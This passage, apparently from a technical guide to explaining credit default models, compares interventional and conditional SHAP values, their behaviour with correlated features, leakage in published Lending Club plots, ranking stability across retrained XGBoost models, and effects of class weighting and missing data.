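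With three or more interacting features, even the main effects can be misleading. Suppose three independent features are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the output is their product. No single feature or pair of features affects the average output by itself. When the output is 1, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3 and an interaction value of 1/4 with each of the other two. Subtracting the interaction values from the SHAP value gives a main effect of 1/3 − 2/4 = −1/6, even though the feature has no effect of its own and the output is positive.

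Vertical spread in a plot of main effects is a sign of interactions among three or more features. The blood pressure plot has little spread, so these interactions probably matter little there. Tree depth also limits how many features can interact, because a tree with at most three splits on the way to a leaf can't combine more than three features. The 2018 mortality model used trees of depth 3. Restricting trees to depth 2 allows only pairwise interactions, which interaction values can describe completely, and trees of depth 1 give an additive model.

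Other measures include larger groups of features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists several, including *n*-Shapley values, which cover interactions of up to *n* features. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), these give an exact breakdown of the output when *n* equals the total number of features. For a default model with 20 features, the full breakdown would have about a million terms per applicant. Stopping at pairs leaves 190 interactions, and adding groups of three raises the total to 1,330, which is too many to inspect one by one.

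## Correlated features and the two ways of leaving a feature out

Most of the examples so far had independent features, but features in real credit data are rarely independent. People with high card limits tend to use a smaller share of them, and a borrower who paid late in August often paid late in July too. With correlated features, interventional SHAP and conditional SHAP give different values for the same model, so switching between them can change the order, colours and even direction of the rows in a summary plot.

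### Two averages for the same unknowns

Both versions use the Shapley formula and differ only in $f_x(S)$, the average output when the features in $S$ are known.

$$\text{Interventional: } f_x(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$\text{Conditional: } f_x(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ is the applicant's values of the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ is randomly drawn values of the unknown ones. Suppose we know that an applicant's card limit is $20,000 but don't know their utilisation. Interventional SHAP averages over the utilisation of everyone in the background sample. Conditional SHAP averages only over people who also have a limit of $20,000. Many papers call the interventional version marginal and the conditional version observational.

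### Which version the software computes

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. But Kernel SHAP, their method for any type of model, approximates those values with interventional ones.

For tree models, SHAP's documentation lists the default as "auto", which computes interventional values if the analyst supplies a background sample and otherwise uses the counts of training cases stored in the trees. The setting dates from version 0.47, and the release notes up to version 0.52.0 of May 2026 list no later change to it. The tree explainer in shapiq uses the stored counts by default. An analyst who wants SHAP values in probabilities has to choose the interventional method, because SHAP's tree explainer doesn't offer that output with the stored counts.

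The path-dependent method, which uses stored counts, mixes conditional and interventional SHAP. Suppose a tree splits on late payments first and then, in each branch, on utilisation. If only the late payment is known, the method follows the late payers' branch and uses the utilisation of late payers, as conditional SHAP would. If only utilisation is known, it weights both branches of the first split by their overall proportions, whatever the utilisation is, as interventional SHAP would. Two trees with identical outputs can therefore have different SHAP values if they split in a different order. Kumar and colleagues class the method as conditional, but note that it can't give credit to a feature the trees never use.

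An analyst needs other software, such as the R package shapr, to compute fully conditional SHAP values. Its Python version has been on the PyPI package index since August 2025, according to Norsk Regnesentral's *py changelog*. Analysts should label a summary plot with the kind of SHAP values it shows, because readers can't tell from the plot itself.

### A clean row for a feature the model ignores

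Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so the average of *x*₂ among people with a given *x*₁ is 0.8·*x*₁, and the average of *x*₁ among people with a given *x*₂ is 0.8·*x*₂. The model's output is *x*₁.

| Known features | Interventional average | Conditional average |
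|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.8·*x*₂ |
| Both | *x*₁ | *x*₁ |

The interventional SHAP values are *x*₁ for the first feature and 0 for the second. The conditional value of the second is ½ × 0.8·*x*₂ + ½ × 0 = 0.4·*x*₂, because *x*₂ helps predict *x*₁ when *x*₁ is not yet known. The conditional value of the first is the remainder, *x*₁ − 0.4·*x*₂.

In a conditional summary plot, the dots for *x*₂ run in perfect order from blue to red, even though changing *x*₂ would never change a prediction. The mean absolute SHAP value of *x*₂ is 0.32, more than half of the 0.58 for *x*₁. The colors in the row for *x*₁ are less neatly ordered, because the positions of its dots also depend on *x*₂.

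Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They drew conditional summary plots with and without a row for body mass index, which the model did not use. When body mass index was included, its SHAP values had a visible spread, and the spreads of the other features narrowed as a result. In the interventional plot, its SHAP values were exactly zero.

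### A row that points the wrong way

A stronger correlation with an important feature can reverse a row. Suppose *x*₁ is the card limit and *x*₂ is utilisation, again with standard normal distributions, but with a correlation of −0.8. The output is

output = 0.2·*x*₁ + *x*₂.

A higher limit slightly raises the predicted risk, perhaps because the borrower can run up more debt, and higher utilisation raises the risk a lot.

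| Known features | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 0.2·*x*₁ | 0.2·*x*₁ − 0.8·*x*₁ = −0.6·*x*₁ |
| *x*₂ | *x*₂ | *x*₂ − 0.16·*x*₂ = 0.84·*x*₂ |
| Both | 0.2·*x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.2·*x*₁ + *x*₂ |

The interventional SHAP value of the limit is 0.2·*x*₁, which matches its coefficient. The conditional value is

½ × (−0.6·*x*₁) + ½ × (0.2·*x*₁ + 0.16·*x*₂) = −0.2·*x*₁ + 0.08·*x*₂.

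The row for the limit now runs from red to blue, with only slight mixing. A lender that had constrained the model to treat higher limits as riskier might think the constraint had failed.

The conditional row correctly shows that people with high limits have lower predicted risk on average, because they use less of their credit. For a person with a limit one standard deviation above average and the utilisation typical of that limit, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Conditional SHAP attributes about −0.26 of this to the limit and −0.34 to utilisation. But raising someone's limit would not lower the prediction.

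Conditional SHAP therefore violates demand monotonicity for the card limit. This rule, from Sundararajan and Najmi, requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, it must not lower the feature's attribution either. Here, raising *x*₁ by 1 raises the output by 0.2 but lowers the feature's SHAP value by 0.2.

Their own example has the output 100*x* + *y* and three equally likely cases, in which (*x*, *y*) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). When *x* = 1, raising *y* from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional SHAP value of *y* from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because *y* is 0 only when *x* is 1, so knowing that *y* is 0 raises the expected output.

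Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley method fills in the unknown features from a single reference case. It always satisfies demand monotonicity, as does interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP is guaranteed to satisfy it only when features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity and four other properties, one of which is that a feature the model ignores gets zero.

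They tested how often such failures occur in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP gave credit to all seven unused features, but they found no significant failures of demand monotonicity. Credit for unused features may well be the more common problem, though one small dataset isn't enough to establish that.

### Combinations that never occur

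Interventional SHAP has the opposite fault, because it runs the model on combinations of values that real applicants rarely or never have. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose an applicant has *x*₁ = 2. Half of the values interventional SHAP draws for *x*₂ are negative, but only about 0.4% of real applicants with *x*₁ = 2 have a negative *x*₂.

Interventional SHAP can combine feature values that cannot occur together. A default model might use a card's limit, its balance and its utilisation, which is the balance divided by the limit. For an applicant who owes $5,000 on a limit of $10,000, interventional SHAP may keep those two values but replace the utilisation of 50% with another applicant's 5%. Kumar and colleagues make this point with a feature that is the product of two others. Such cases never appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them are weak evidence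 of what it learned, yet they affect the SHAP values.

The fault does no harm in the examples above because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere, but it can do a great deal of harm in other models. Suppose two credit bureaus each report whether an applicant has defaulted before. Their reports, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always agree, and both are 1 for half of the applicants. The table shows the SHAP values for one of those applicants under three models.

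| Output of the model | Interventional SHAP values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Conditional SHAP values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| *x*₁, plus 10 if *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 | 3.00 and −2.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Each real applicant gets the same score from all three models. In the third model, a default reported by the second bureau seems to lower the risk by 2.5, but only because of how the model would score an applicant if the bureaus disagreed. A tree model's errors would probably be smaller, because its leaves hold values fitted to real cases, but test data couldn't reveal them either.

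This weakness also allows deliberate deception. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic cases. They reduced that feature's SHAP value to zero by changing only how the models behaved on unrealistic cases.

### Six months of repayment status

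The six monthly repayment codes in the Taiwan credit card data are correlated with each other. To see how this affects the ranking, suppose they are perfect copies, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Together they add 0.6 to the log-odds of default per standard deviation, and utilisation, which is independent of them, adds 0.3. A model that spreads the 0.6 evenly over the six months makes the same predictions as one that puts all of it on September.

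| Mean absolute SHAP value | Model that uses all six months | Model that uses only September |
|---|---|---|
| September, interventional | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Each other month, interventional | 0.08 | 0 |
| Each month, conditional | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Utilisation, either version | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Repayment history matters twice as much as utilisation in both models. Yet utilisation is in the top row of three of the four possible plots, and a plot limited to a few rows might leave out some of the months. Repayment comes first only in the interventional plot of the September model, where the other five months look irrelevant.

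Adding up the six SHAP values for each applicant before taking the absolute value solves the problem, and gives 0.48 in every case. The order of these steps matters because correlated features can also have large effects in opposite directions. A linear model might give August a coefficient of 1.5 and September −0.9. The interventional rows would then have mean absolute values of 1.20 and 0.72, and September's would run from red to blue, although the two months together contribute only 0.48.

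Under conditional SHAP, a duplicate also changes the credit given to features that have no duplicate. Applicant E, the late payer with 70% utilisation, had SHAP values of 1.70 for the late payment and 1.05 for utilisation. Suppose the lender adds a second record of the same late payment to the list of features being explained. At least one of the two records now comes before utilisation in two thirds of orders, so utilisation gets ⅓ × 0.75 + ⅔ × 1.35 = 1.15. Each record of the late payment gets 0.80, so utilisation now ranks first for this applicant. Kumar and colleagues, who derive the general formulas, conclude that two audits of effectively the same model could produce different results just because their feature lists differed.

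A short row can therefore belong to a useless feature or to one that shares its information with others. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, a simulation study from 2026, defines two measures that separate these cases. Marginal importance is how much the feature alone improves predictions over using no features. Conditional importance is how much it improves them when all the other features are already available. Each of the six copies would have high marginal importance and zero conditional importance, while a useless feature would score zero on both. These measures describe gains in accuracy, so they complement the SHAP values but can't replace them.

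### The dispute over which version is right

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends interventional SHAP with a causal argument. It distinguishes the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the model. A person's card limit and utilisation may influence each other, but entering a higher limit doesn't change the number in the utilisation field. To measure how one input affects the output, one should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the interventional average does. This doesn't require knowing how limits and utilisation affect each other in the world.

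On this view, the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's software was better than the definition it approximated. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

Aas, Jullum and Løland, who developed some of those improvements, took the opposite position for risk management. As Sarpong and Commey recount, they objected that interventional SHAP tests the model where there are no data and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. The example of the two credit bureaus supports them best. A lender will only use the model on real applicants, and conditional SHAP gives the same explanation to models whose predictions agree for all of those applicants. It can also reveal that a model has indirect access to information that the lender left out.

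Chen and colleagues argue that each side is right for a different purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking.

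That result was certain in advance, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear model's output by exactly the interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could do better. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature at a time, whereas someone who pays off a card lowers both the balance and the utilisation. The test illustrates what interventional SHAP measures but gives little independent evidence that it is useful to applicants.

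The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did, because conditional SHAP also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out.

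But interventional SHAP was about as successful as the conditional calculation when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Researchers who want to learn about the world rather than one particular model may find it more practical to change the model than the explanation.

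A summary plot is usually meant to show how a model uses its features, and the interventional version is the better default for that. Conditional SHAP can reverse the direction of an effect even in a two-feature linear model, where the correct direction is obvious. With the interventional version, however, the analyst has to look out for tightly linked features and either drop the redundant ones before training or explain them as a group.

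Readers may also find versions that ignore correlation easier to understand. In a human evaluation of several Shapley methods in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each unknown feature separately. Its explanations can still mislead, because it also breaks the correlations among the unknown features and so produces even more unrealistic cases than ordinary interventional SHAP.

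### Ways between the two

Several methods are meant to keep the advantages of both versions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses assumptions about how the features influence each other. It gives the interventional values if two features are correlated only because of a common cause, and the conditional values if each influences the other.

When the influence runs one way, the attribution depends on its direction. In the model whose output is *x*₁, the unused *x*₂ gets 0.4·*x*₂ if *x*₂ influences *x*₁, since changing *x*₂ in the world would then change the prediction, and zero if *x*₁ influences *x*₂. This distinction is sensible but requires causal knowledge that lenders often lack. For example, it is hard to tell how much of the link between high limits and low utilisation comes from the limits themselves and how much from banks raising the limits of people who borrow little.

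Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which computes the interventional average over realistic cases only. A separate classifier identifies which artificial cases resemble the data. This keeps a model's strange behavior on unrealistic cases from affecting the result, but it again gives some credit to features the model doesn't use. With the two credit bureaus, the reports agree in every realistic case, so ManifoldShap gives each report 0.25, as conditional SHAP does, even if the model uses only one of them. The result also depends on the classifier's cutoff for counting a case as realistic.

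When features are linked by an exact rule, *RelShap* (2026) fills in the determined feature from the features that determine it. In a linear model where one feature fixes the value of another, this moves half of the determined feature's interventional SHAP value to the determining feature. The method removes only some of the impossible cases, because it still draws the determining feature from the whole sample when the determined feature is the known one.

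### Estimating conditional values

Conditional SHAP is hard to compute because it needs a separate average for every set of known features, and few people match an applicant exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the result of using exact matches anyway. When each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, any single feature identifies the applicant and so reveals the full output. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. If this were true of every applicant, every row of the summary plot would have its dots in the same positions.

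*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares alternatives to averaging over identical applicants. One method averages over similar applicants, but few are similar in ten features at once. Another assumes that the features follow a known distribution, such as the normal, and calculates the averages from it. A third trains a model to generate realistic values for the unknown features. The regression method trains a second model to predict the classifier's output from the known features alone.

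They found that assuming a distribution was the most accurate approach when the assumption was nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, as it usually is, they recommend generating values or using a regression model of the same type as the model being explained.

Regression normally requires training a new model for each set of known features, or 254 models for eight features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. Olsen and Christensen give it the known features of the training cases with the original model's outputs, and it estimates the average output for the case being explained.

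The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measure the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated average output, averaged over all sets of known features. A lower error indicates better estimates, but even perfect estimates would not bring it to zero, because some features are unknown.

| Dataset | Features | Model being explained | Assuming independence | Best other method | TabPFN |
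|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 8 | Smooth regression | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Linear regression | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income | 14 | CatBoost | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The independence column shows the error from using interventional averages as estimates of the conditional ones. For the abalone data, where the numerical features have an average correlation of 0.89, this error is eight times the lowest error, so the choice between the two versions matters a great deal in such data.

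TabPFN was the most accurate method for the two smooth models. On the abalone data it took 4 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for its closest rival, although it ran on a graphics processor and the rival on an ordinary one. It did worse on the two models made of decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. On the wine data its error was nearly twice that of the best method and not far below that of assuming independence, though Olsen and Christensen call the difference slight. This matters for lenders, whose models for predicting default are often made of trees.

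The computation is also still slow for a summary plot. In the census test, explaining the predictions for only 162 people took TabPFN between 11 hours and three days, depending on its settings. The most accurate method took 35 days. A default model with 20 features has 64 times as many sets of known features as one with 14.

Estimation error can also affect the ranking of the rows. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), shapr does not give confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional values. The paper derives such intervals for a feature's importance across a whole population, but not for the individual dots. These intervals would help an analyst judge whether features in neighbouring rows differ in importance.

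## Summary plots of credit default models, and how stable they are

A summary plot can describe a model correctly and still not help with lending decisions, because the model may use information that isn't available when a borrower applies. Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) published an example in *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*. They trained an XGBoost model on Lending Club records to tell fully repaid loans from defaulted ones, then drew summary plots for samples of 100 and 2,000 test loans. The five most important features are listed below, from the top row down.

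| Feature | What it records | When the lender learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments | Payments received to date | During repayment |
| Loan amount | The amount the borrower applied for | At application |
| Last payment | The size of the latest payment | During repayment |
| Interest received | Interest received to date | During repayment |
| Recoveries | Money collected after a charge-off | After default |

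Low total payments and high recoveries raise the predicted risk. Both directions are correct for this model, but they are almost true by definition. A borrower who stops paying has paid less in total. Recoveries are collected after a charge-off, when the lender writes the loan off as a loss, and the study counts charged-off loans as defaults, so any loan with recoveries has already defaulted.

Using information from after the moment of prediction is called leakage, and implausibly good test results are a common symptom. The XGBoost model caught 97% of the defaults with almost no false alarms. Credit analysts often measure performance with the KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) statistic, the largest gap, over all possible cutoffs, between the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters that a model flags. For the XGBoost model, it must be about 0.97 or higher. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*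 gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual acceptable range and treats values above 0.8 as a possible sign of overfitting.

Leakage can also affect the row for loan amount, the only one of the five features that a lender knows in advance. Someone who has paid $11,000 has probably repaid a loan of $10,000 but not one of $20,000. In a model that includes total payments, a larger loan therefore raises the predicted risk partly because it means a larger shortfall. This fits the dependence plot for loan amount, where total payments account for most of the vertical spread. A model limited to facts from the application might show a much weaker effect of loan amount.

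Hadji Misheva and colleagues don't warn about any of this, although their data dictionary describes recoveries as coming after a charge-off. They conclude that the explanations are in line with financial logic and can give companies confidence when they approve loans. But a new applicant has made no payments, and the plot associates zero payments with the highest risk.

The plot is still useful, because readers can spot the leak if they ask when the lender records each feature. The order of the rows is less helpful. Recoveries were the only important feature by XGBoost's own importance score, which measures how much a feature's splits improve the model's fit, but they are fifth in the summary plot. Loans without recoveries probably have small SHAP values for that feature, which keeps its average low, as with the bankruptcy feature.

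Hadji Misheva and colleagues also found the same top 20 features in both samples of loans and took this as a reason to trust the model more. This is a weak reason, because a feature that reveals the outcome will be important in almost any sample.

### One hundred models from the same data

Stability is still worth measuring, because a lender will retrain its model many times. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* trained 100 XGBoost models on the 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Each model had 79 features, because the study split the repayment codes and other categories into yes-or-no features.

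The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781 and KS statistics from 0.413 to 0.436, so a lender would have little reason to prefer one over another. The study ranked each model's features by total absolute SHAP value, which gives the same order as ranking by the mean absolute value.

| Feature | Highest rank | Lowest rank | Number of different ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
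| Two months late in September | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| September bill | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| September payment | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| August payment | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Revolving credit in August | 15 | 61 | 25 |
| Eight months late in April | 79 | 79 | 1 |

Credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models. The least stable features were in the middle of the ranking, and the six that took the largest number of different ranks had average ranks between 24 and 37. A plot with ten rows would include the top five features every time. A plot with 20 rows would include August revolving credit for only some seeds.

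That feature applies to 15,730 accounts, more than half of the total, so a shortage of cases can't explain its instability. More likely, other features contain the same information. Many of these customers probably also carried a balance in July or September. The trees can split on any of these features with similar results, so which one appears important may depend on the seed. The study did not test this.

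Stability at the bottom of the ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is reliable, because a model may barely use those features. For example, only two accounts were eight months late in April, so the feature for that status can hardly affect a model. If the trees never use a feature, all its SHAP values are zero, and its rank among other unused features depends on how the software breaks ties.

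The top rank also depends partly on how the variables were coded. Credit limit is a single feature, while September's repayment status is split across several, one of which ranks second by itself. If the study had added up the SHAP values of those repayment features for each account before ranking, repayment status might well have come first.

The study tested the features' ranks but not the directions of their effects. Ranks based on absolute values would be the same if a row's colours were reversed, so the results don't show whether a high credit limit lowered the predicted risk in all 100 models. An analyst could check this by comparing the average SHAP value for credit limit between the accounts with the highest and lowest limits in each model.

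### How Kendall's W can hide large swings

The study measures the overall agreement between the 100 rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every feature has the same average rank. Its value was 0.9775. The formula is

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, $R_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s ranks over all models, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. Suppose one model ranks three features 1, 2 and 3, and another ranks them 1, 3 and 2. The sums are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so $S$ = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and $W$ = 72/96 = 0.75.

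W also equals the variance of the features' average ranks divided by the variance of all the ranks. The ranks from 1 to 79 have a variance of (79² − 1)/12 = 520. With a W of 0.9775, 2.25% of this variance, or 11.7, comes from ranks changing between models. The square root of 11.7 is about 3.4, so a feature's rank typically differed from its average by three or four places.

One very unstable feature hardly changes W. If revolving credit in August had ranked 15th in half the models and 61st in the other half, its ranks would have a variance of 529. Averaged over 79 features, that would lower W by only 529/(79 × 520), or 0.013. Features that stay at the bottom keep W high, because W gives every position equal weight.

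The study also reports that the agreement is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. But the test only compares the result with random rankings, so even very weak agreement can be significant. With 100 models and 79 features, a W of about 0.016 would reach that p-value. For a summary plot, the range of ranks for each feature is more informative than W or the p-value.

### Other models and other cases

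Kendall's W can also measure how much a ranking depends on the cases in the plot. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) trained several kinds of model on a dataset of 590,540 online transactions. They drew 30 samples of 200 test transactions and ranked the features in each sample without retraining the models.

W was 0.99 for XGBoost. It was much lower for the two neural networks, at 0.50 for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences, and 0.51 for a transformer. Some of this gap may come from the explanation methods, because Tree SHAP calculates exact values while the methods for the neural networks approximate them. When Uddin and Aziz applied two such methods to the same LSTM, the resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.49.

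The XGBoost result is not directly comparable with the 0.98 from Taiwan, because both the type of test and the number of features differ. If the rankings covered all 431 features in the fraud data, a W of 0.99 would mean that a feature's rank typically varied by about 12 places. For the LSTM, the typical variation would be about 88 places.

Uddin and Aziz consider XGBoost's explanations suitable for regulatory documentation, partly because of this stability. They also tested how well each model detected fraud using only its five top-ranked features. XGBoost scored 0.50 and the LSTM scored 0.49, and they describe the LSTM's score as near chance. So although XGBoost's top five features were stable, they were apparently no more sufficient for detecting fraud than the LSTM's.

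García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) found that interventional and path-dependent SHAP values were very similar on a real credit risk database, even though features were correlated. The choice between these two settings may therefore matter less in practice than the worst-case examples suggest. A more serious problem was that a borrower's explanation depended on the rest of the portfolio. They point out that customers and regulators expect an explanation to stay the same as long as the borrower does.

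The plot also depends on which cases analysts choose to explain. In *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used climate data and ordinary credit data to predict defaults on 4,172 loans to small farm businesses. Their SHAP analysis covers 491 borrowers whose predictions were uncertain with ordinary data alone and improved most when climate data was added. Waterlogging from rain was the most influential climate risk in this group. The result may help rank the climate risks, but it probably exaggerates their importance for the average borrower, because the selection favours cases where climate mattered.

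### When defaults are rare

If only 2% of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is right 98% of the time, so analysts often give defaults more weight in training. Provenzano, Trifirò and colleagues (2020) did this in *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring*, an early study that used 919,636 annual financial statements from Italian companies. They weighted each default by the ratio of non-defaults to defaults.

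With a default rate of 2%, balanced class weights would make each default count as much as 49 non-defaults. In a model that fits perfectly, this multiplies every company's predicted odds of default by 49. The base value in log-odds rises by 3.9, and the SHAP values in log-odds don't change. SHAP values in probabilities do change, because a company with a true risk of 2% gets a predicted risk of 50%. No real model fits perfectly, so the weights can also affect which splits the trees use.

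Provenzano and colleagues corrected the distorted probabilities with a second model, a logistic regression that gives each leaf of the trees a new weight. The AUC was 95.0% before and after, so the correction probably changed the overall ranking of the companies very little. But their summary plot shows the first model, while the default probabilities and credit ratings come from the second. The new leaf weights could have changed the size or even the direction of some effects.

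Another approach is to add artificial defaulters to the data. A popular method called SMOTE creates them by combining the feature values of similar real defaulters. Uddin and Aziz warn that analysts who do this before setting aside test data can also end up with artificial cases in the SHAP background sample, so they added artificial cases only to the training data. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* did not use resampling because the imbalance was moderate, with 22% of the Taiwanese accounts defaulting.

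A simple example shows how much the background sample can affect SHAP values. Suppose 5% of applicants default, and 58% of defaulters and 18% of other applicants have a late payment on file. In an additive model, a late payment adds 1.5 to the log-odds of default. The two columns differ only in whether the background sample contains the real mix of applicants or equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters.

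| | Real mix | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of background cases with a late payment | 20% | 38% |
| SHAP value with a late payment | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| SHAP value without one | −0.30 | −0.57 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value among real applicants | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The balanced background raises the feature's importance by a third, which could move its row up the plot even though the model is the same.

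### When values are missing

Credit files often have gaps. Lenders can drop incomplete records, fill in the gaps, or leave them blank for a model such as XGBoost to handle, and each choice can change the plot. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared filling in the gaps with leaving them blank. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values at random from several datasets, including one on Californian housing and one on diabetes.

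As a reference, they used a linear regression trained on the complete data. They compared its SHAP values with those of linear regressions trained after six methods had filled in the missing values, and with those of an XGBoost model that received the data with the missing values left blank.

The simplest method replaces each missing value with the feature's average. Vo and colleagues show that, in a linear model with one feature, cases with a missing value then get a SHAP value of exactly zero because they don't differ from the average. If 30% of a lender's applicants have no recorded income, 30% of the dots in the income row will be at zero. The mean absolute SHAP value will also be about 30% lower if the coefficient stays the same. A reader could mistake these applicants for people with average incomes.

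In the housing data, the ranking changed even when only 20% of the values were missing. Latitude ranked first in the reference model, but median income ranked first with all six methods. The directions were more robust. High incomes raised the output and low incomes lowered it, regardless of the method or how many values were missing.

The XGBoost plots looked very different from the reference, and Vo and colleagues conclude that leaving missing values unfilled can seriously affect explanations. Their comparison can't fully support this, because it changes the type of model as well as the treatment of missing values. If the missing values were the main cause, the difference from the reference should grow as more values are missing. In the housing data, the mean squared difference from the reference SHAP values barely changed, from 0.354 with 20% of values missing to 0.346 with 80% missing,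 though in the diabetes data it rose from 0.063 to 0.224.

Grey dots in these plots mark missing values, and a cluster of them far from zero doesn't prove that missing values are meaningful. Vo and colleagues deleted 40% of the housing values at random, so a blank contained no information about the house. Blank incomes still had SHAP values as high as 1.6.

In credit data, missing values could often be informative. An applicant may have a reason for leaving income blank, and filling the gap with an average hides the fact that it was blank. Lenders can check by comparing the default rates of applicants with and without a recorded income.

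### Tests against known effects

A stable plot can still be wrong. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* describes how the research organisation FinRegLab evaluated explanation tools for lenders, assessing fidelity separately from consistency. Fidelity is hard to test on real loans because nobody knows the true effects, so researchers simulate data.

For *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, Alonso and Carbó (2022) created 250 artificial default datasets, each with 45 to 100 features and a default rate of 3% to 7%. They reduced a feature's importance by making its values more similar for defaulters and non-defaulters, or by adding noise, outliers or missing values. The sum of these four changes determined the feature's true importance rank.

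They trained an XGBoost model and a deep neural network on each dataset and compared the SHAP ranking with the true one, using a measure called rank-biased overlap. For each value of *d*, it calculates the share of the top *d* features that the two lists have in common, then averages these shares, with less weight on larger values of *d*. In the version that focuses on the top features, the first ten positions have 78% of the weight. Two random orderings of 71 features, the median number, would score about 0.19.

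| | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.881 | 0.831 |
| SHAP, focus on top features | 0.663 | 0.558 |
| Permutation importance, focus on top features | 0.564 | 0.555 |

Permutation importance measures how much the AUC falls when an analyst shuffles a feature's values. SHAP was clearly better than permutation importance for XGBoost, but the difference was not statistically significant for the neural network. SHAP's scores for XGBoost varied widely between datasets, from 0.337 to 0.867. In one dataset with 76 features, SHAP ranked the most important feature first, but it ranked the second most important 10th and the third 15th.

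These errors may come from the model rather than from SHAP. If the model failed to learn the true effects, even an accurate explanation of it would differ from the truth. The true ranking is also debatable, because it assumes that, for example, 10% more gaps and 10% more noise do equal harm. However, the correlations between features were never stronger than about 0.1, which makes the test easier than real credit data would be.

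Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation separates the model's errors from the explanation more cleanly. Replacing the trained model with the true formula rarely changed which contribution was largest for a declined applicant. This suggests that the main reasons for a decline can be nearly the same under a well-trained default model as under the true formula, at least in simulated data with related features grouped.

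Alonso and Carbó tested the order of the features but not the direction of their effects. Their method would also allow a test of direction, because it draws each feature from separate distributions for defaulters and non-defaulters. An analyst would know which group tends to have higher values of a feature, and could check whether the red dots in that feature's row are on the correct side.

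## What the plot does and does not reveal about the model's logic

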